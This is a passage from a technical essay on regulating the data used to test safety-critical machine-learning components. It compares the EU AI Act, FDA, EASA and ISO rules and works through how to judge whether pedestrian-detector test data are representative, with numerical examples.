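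Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. The Act lets developers choose the threshold, provided it suits the system's intended purpose. Article 9 also links these requirements to safety by requiring developers to identify the system's risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

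Article 10 lets developers achieve the required properties across a combination of datasets instead of in each one, which could weaken the rule considerably. SMIRK's datasets together contain all eight of the simulator's pedestrians, but its verification data contain only three. On a literal reading, such data could qualify as complete, even though nobody had independently verified the component on the other five pedestrians.

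The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as road-traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Developers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but only after the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies are writing such a standard, prEN 18284, on dataset quality and governance. It was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the postponement, partly because such standards were not ready. The German standards body DIN (2026) has published general requirements for AI test datasets, but a national specification does not give developers that presumption.

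Even in 2028, Article 10 will not apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains. They have their own approval laws, which the Act amends so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to these requirements. A network that detects pedestrians could fall directly under Article 10 if it runs in a roadside camera that holds the traffic lights at red for them, but not if it runs in a car.

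### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, such as software that marks possible tumours on X-rays. The guidance recommends test data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends that manufacturers report results for relevant subgroups, with confidence intervals. It sets no general minimum accuracy, and the manufacturer has to justify the size of the study.

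The FDA's guidance on software that helps radiologists separates a test of the software alone from a study of doctors who read images with and without it. Suppose 100 X-rays each show a tumour. The software finds 90 of the tumours, and the doctors, working alone, find 85. The software marks nine of the 15 that the doctors missed, but they dismiss six of those marks as false alarms, so with its help they find 88. A test of the software alone would give its score of 90% but wouldn't measure this gain of only three tumours, just as a test of a car's detection software doesn't measure whether the car will brake.

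A study of this kind resembles a closed-loop test because it measures what the whole system does with the component's output. But it doesn't measure clinical outcomes. Finding three more tumours helps patients only if earlier treatment improves their health, and that may take years to establish. Labels are easier to check in medicine than in driving, because a biopsy can often confirm whether a tumour was there, while the label on a street image usually rests on what an annotator could see in that same image.

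| Text | What counts as adequate data | Numerical minimum | Link to the safety of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Enough evidence about known and unknown hazardous scenarios | None; manufacturer sets a criterion | Criterion applies to the whole car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data that meet requirements written by the developer | None | Traceability required, no specific method |
| EASA guidance | Data that cover the ODD and resemble the inputs in use | None; applicant specifies | Evidence must connect to the safety assessment |
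| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Data that meet requirements set for the system | Thresholds depend on the system | Strictest assurance levels excluded |
| EU AI Act | Relevant, sufficiently representative, as complete and correct as possible | None; developer sets thresholds | Risk management; no direct effect on cars or aircraft |
| FDA draft guidance | Independent data that represent the intended patients | None in general | Studies of doctors using the device, where relevant |

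### Checking "sufficiently representative"

The developer of a pedestrian detector has to decide what the test data should represent before anyone can check whether they are sufficiently representative. They could represent everyone who walks in the country, everyone a car encounters, or everyone a car comes close to hitting. Children make up a larger share of pedestrians near schools than on main roads, and people who walk at night are rarer than their share of fatal accidents suggests. The right population for estimating how often the car will miss someone is the encounters in which it may have to brake. The developer also has to choose the region and the years, since a detector on sale until 2032 will have to detect people wearing clothes and riding scooters that have not been designed yet.

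The developer must next decide which characteristics to compare. A dataset can match the road in people's ages, weather and time of day and still contain no one in a wheelchair. For each characteristic, the developer needs to know its distribution both in the dataset and on the road. The distribution on the road is usually much harder to obtain, because accident records leave out encounters that ended without an accident, and recordings from existing cars cover only the places where those cars drive.

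The developer then has to decide how close the two distributions must be. A significance test can give the wrong result, because it can reject a large dataset that matches closely and accept a small one that matches less well. Take the earlier detector, with miss rates of 1% by day and 10% at night, and a true overall rate of 1.9% because 10% of encounters happen at night. A dataset of 100 pedestrians with 15 at night passes, because the difference is within the range of chance, although its mixture would give an average miss rate of 2.35%. A dataset of 100,000 pedestrians with 10,500 at night is far outside that range and fails, although its mixture would give 1.945%, which is much closer to the true rate.

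A more useful tolerance limits the error in the measured miss rate. If the mixture may shift the miss rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, the night-time share has to lie between about 8.9% and 11.1%. But these limits depend on how much worse the detector is at night. If it missed 2% of pedestrians at night instead of 10%, any share up to 20% would be close enough. The same dataset can therefore be representative enough for one detector and not for another, so a developer can't certify it once for every model.

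The developer must also decide which claims the data need to support. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a representative dataset of 5,000 pedestrians contains five wheelchair users. A detector that misses 40% of wheelchair users would have an 8% chance of finding all five. Those data may support a claim about pedestrians in general, but not the claim that the detector works for wheelchair users. To support that claim, the developer has to collect data on many more wheelchair users than a representative sample contains.

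An inspector could check all these decisions if the developer wrote them down in advance. Without those decisions, "sufficiently representative" means little more than that the developer considered whether the data were representative.

### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

Developers find these decisions hard partly because machine learning and safety engineering start from different assumptions. Machine-learning researchers usually take the dataset as given and try to lower the average error. Safety engineers start with the harm and work backwards to what each part must do. The National Academies' *A Research Agenda to Bridge Machine Learning and Safety Engineering* (2025) concludes that combining the two requires a new engineering discipline. It finds that general performance metrics are not enough to judge safety, that few public datasets exist for safety-critical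 uses, and that there is little research on how to evaluate trained components once they are built into a system.

The National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that current trained components fall short of safety-critical standards because their developers rely on statistical methods that give little weight to rare events. The committee wants verified levels of accuracy throughout the domain in which the system operates. A system containing such a component can still be safe if another part of the system catches its errors. The committee expects designers to plan for a component that will never be perfect.

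It suggests that designers specify data by amount and by "dimensions of variability", such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles. They would train the component on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy and use the curve to set a target. The target balances the cost of data against the remaining errors and the cost of handling them elsewhere in the system. This is realistic, but a manufacturer could misuse it to justify whatever miss rate fits its budget. The maximum miss rate has to come from the safety goal, before anyone considers cost.

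The research agenda also proposes testing risk against a range of operating conditions instead of a single operational profile. With the day and night miss rates used above, a night-time share between 5% and 30% gives an overall miss rate between 1.45% and 3.7%. A developer who designs for 3.7% doesn't need to know the exact share, which makes the requirement for "representative" data somewhat easier to meet. However, the detector then has to be good enough for the darkest winter month all year round.

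The National Academies committee also wants a separate team to write its own data requirements for verification, and regards agreement between independent teams as a sign that the requirements are valid. Engineers could also use the overlap between the teams' lists to estimate how many conditions both missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. If one team lists 40 relevant conditions, another lists 50, and 32 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 32, or about 62. The teams have found 58 between them, so about four are probably missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same conditions. For example, two teams from the same sunny city might both overlook fog.

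Developers cannot check some assumptions until the product is in use. For example, they can test a detector of unfamiliar objects only on objects that someone has already thought of. The committee concludes that developers cannot check before deployment whether these examples represent the unfamiliar objects the detector will encounter. A law that requires representative data before sale therefore depends on monitoring afterwards, which EASA and ISO/PAS 8800 both include.

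### Fixed minimums or the developer's choice

The best argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that the same miss rate can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. In the freight train calculation, each of six recognisers could miss 10% of obstacles if their errors were independent. A driverless car with a single camera would need a far lower miss rate. A legal limit of 1% for every detector would make the railway improve its recognisers when it should be looking for causes that make all six fail together. The carmaker could meet the limit with a detector that misses every wheelchair user. Developers might also tune their models to an official test dataset until a good score on it meant little.

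Supporters of fixed minimums can point to the SMIRK team, which had none to follow. It borrowed its detection requirement from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and verified another requirement against a looser limit than the written one. The team had no product to sell. A company with a launch date has a stronger reason to find its data sufficient, and an inspector with no minimum to cite will struggle to disagree. Fixed minimums also let buyers compare products and help small firms that cannot afford to derive their own.

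Regulators set minimum safety requirements, but usually for the whole vehicle rather than for its machine-learning components. Aviation regulators limit failure rates, and NHTSA's 2024 emergency-braking rule requires cars to avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy in track tests by day and in the dark. A manufacturer can meet such a rule with any combination of cameras, radar and software. Track tests cover only a few scenarios with a few dummies, so a car can pass and still fail to detect people who look different from the dummies.

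The convincing arguments against a fixed miss rate for components don't apply to minimum standards of evidence. A regulator could require every developer to score whole encounters as well as single images, state results with 95% confidence, and report them for each type of pedestrian at each distance. These requirements wouldn't dictate a design, and they would have exposed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker. The regulator's list of pedestrian types would be incomplete, like all the others, but the regulator could add to it after every accident and recall, and the additions would apply to every manufacturer.
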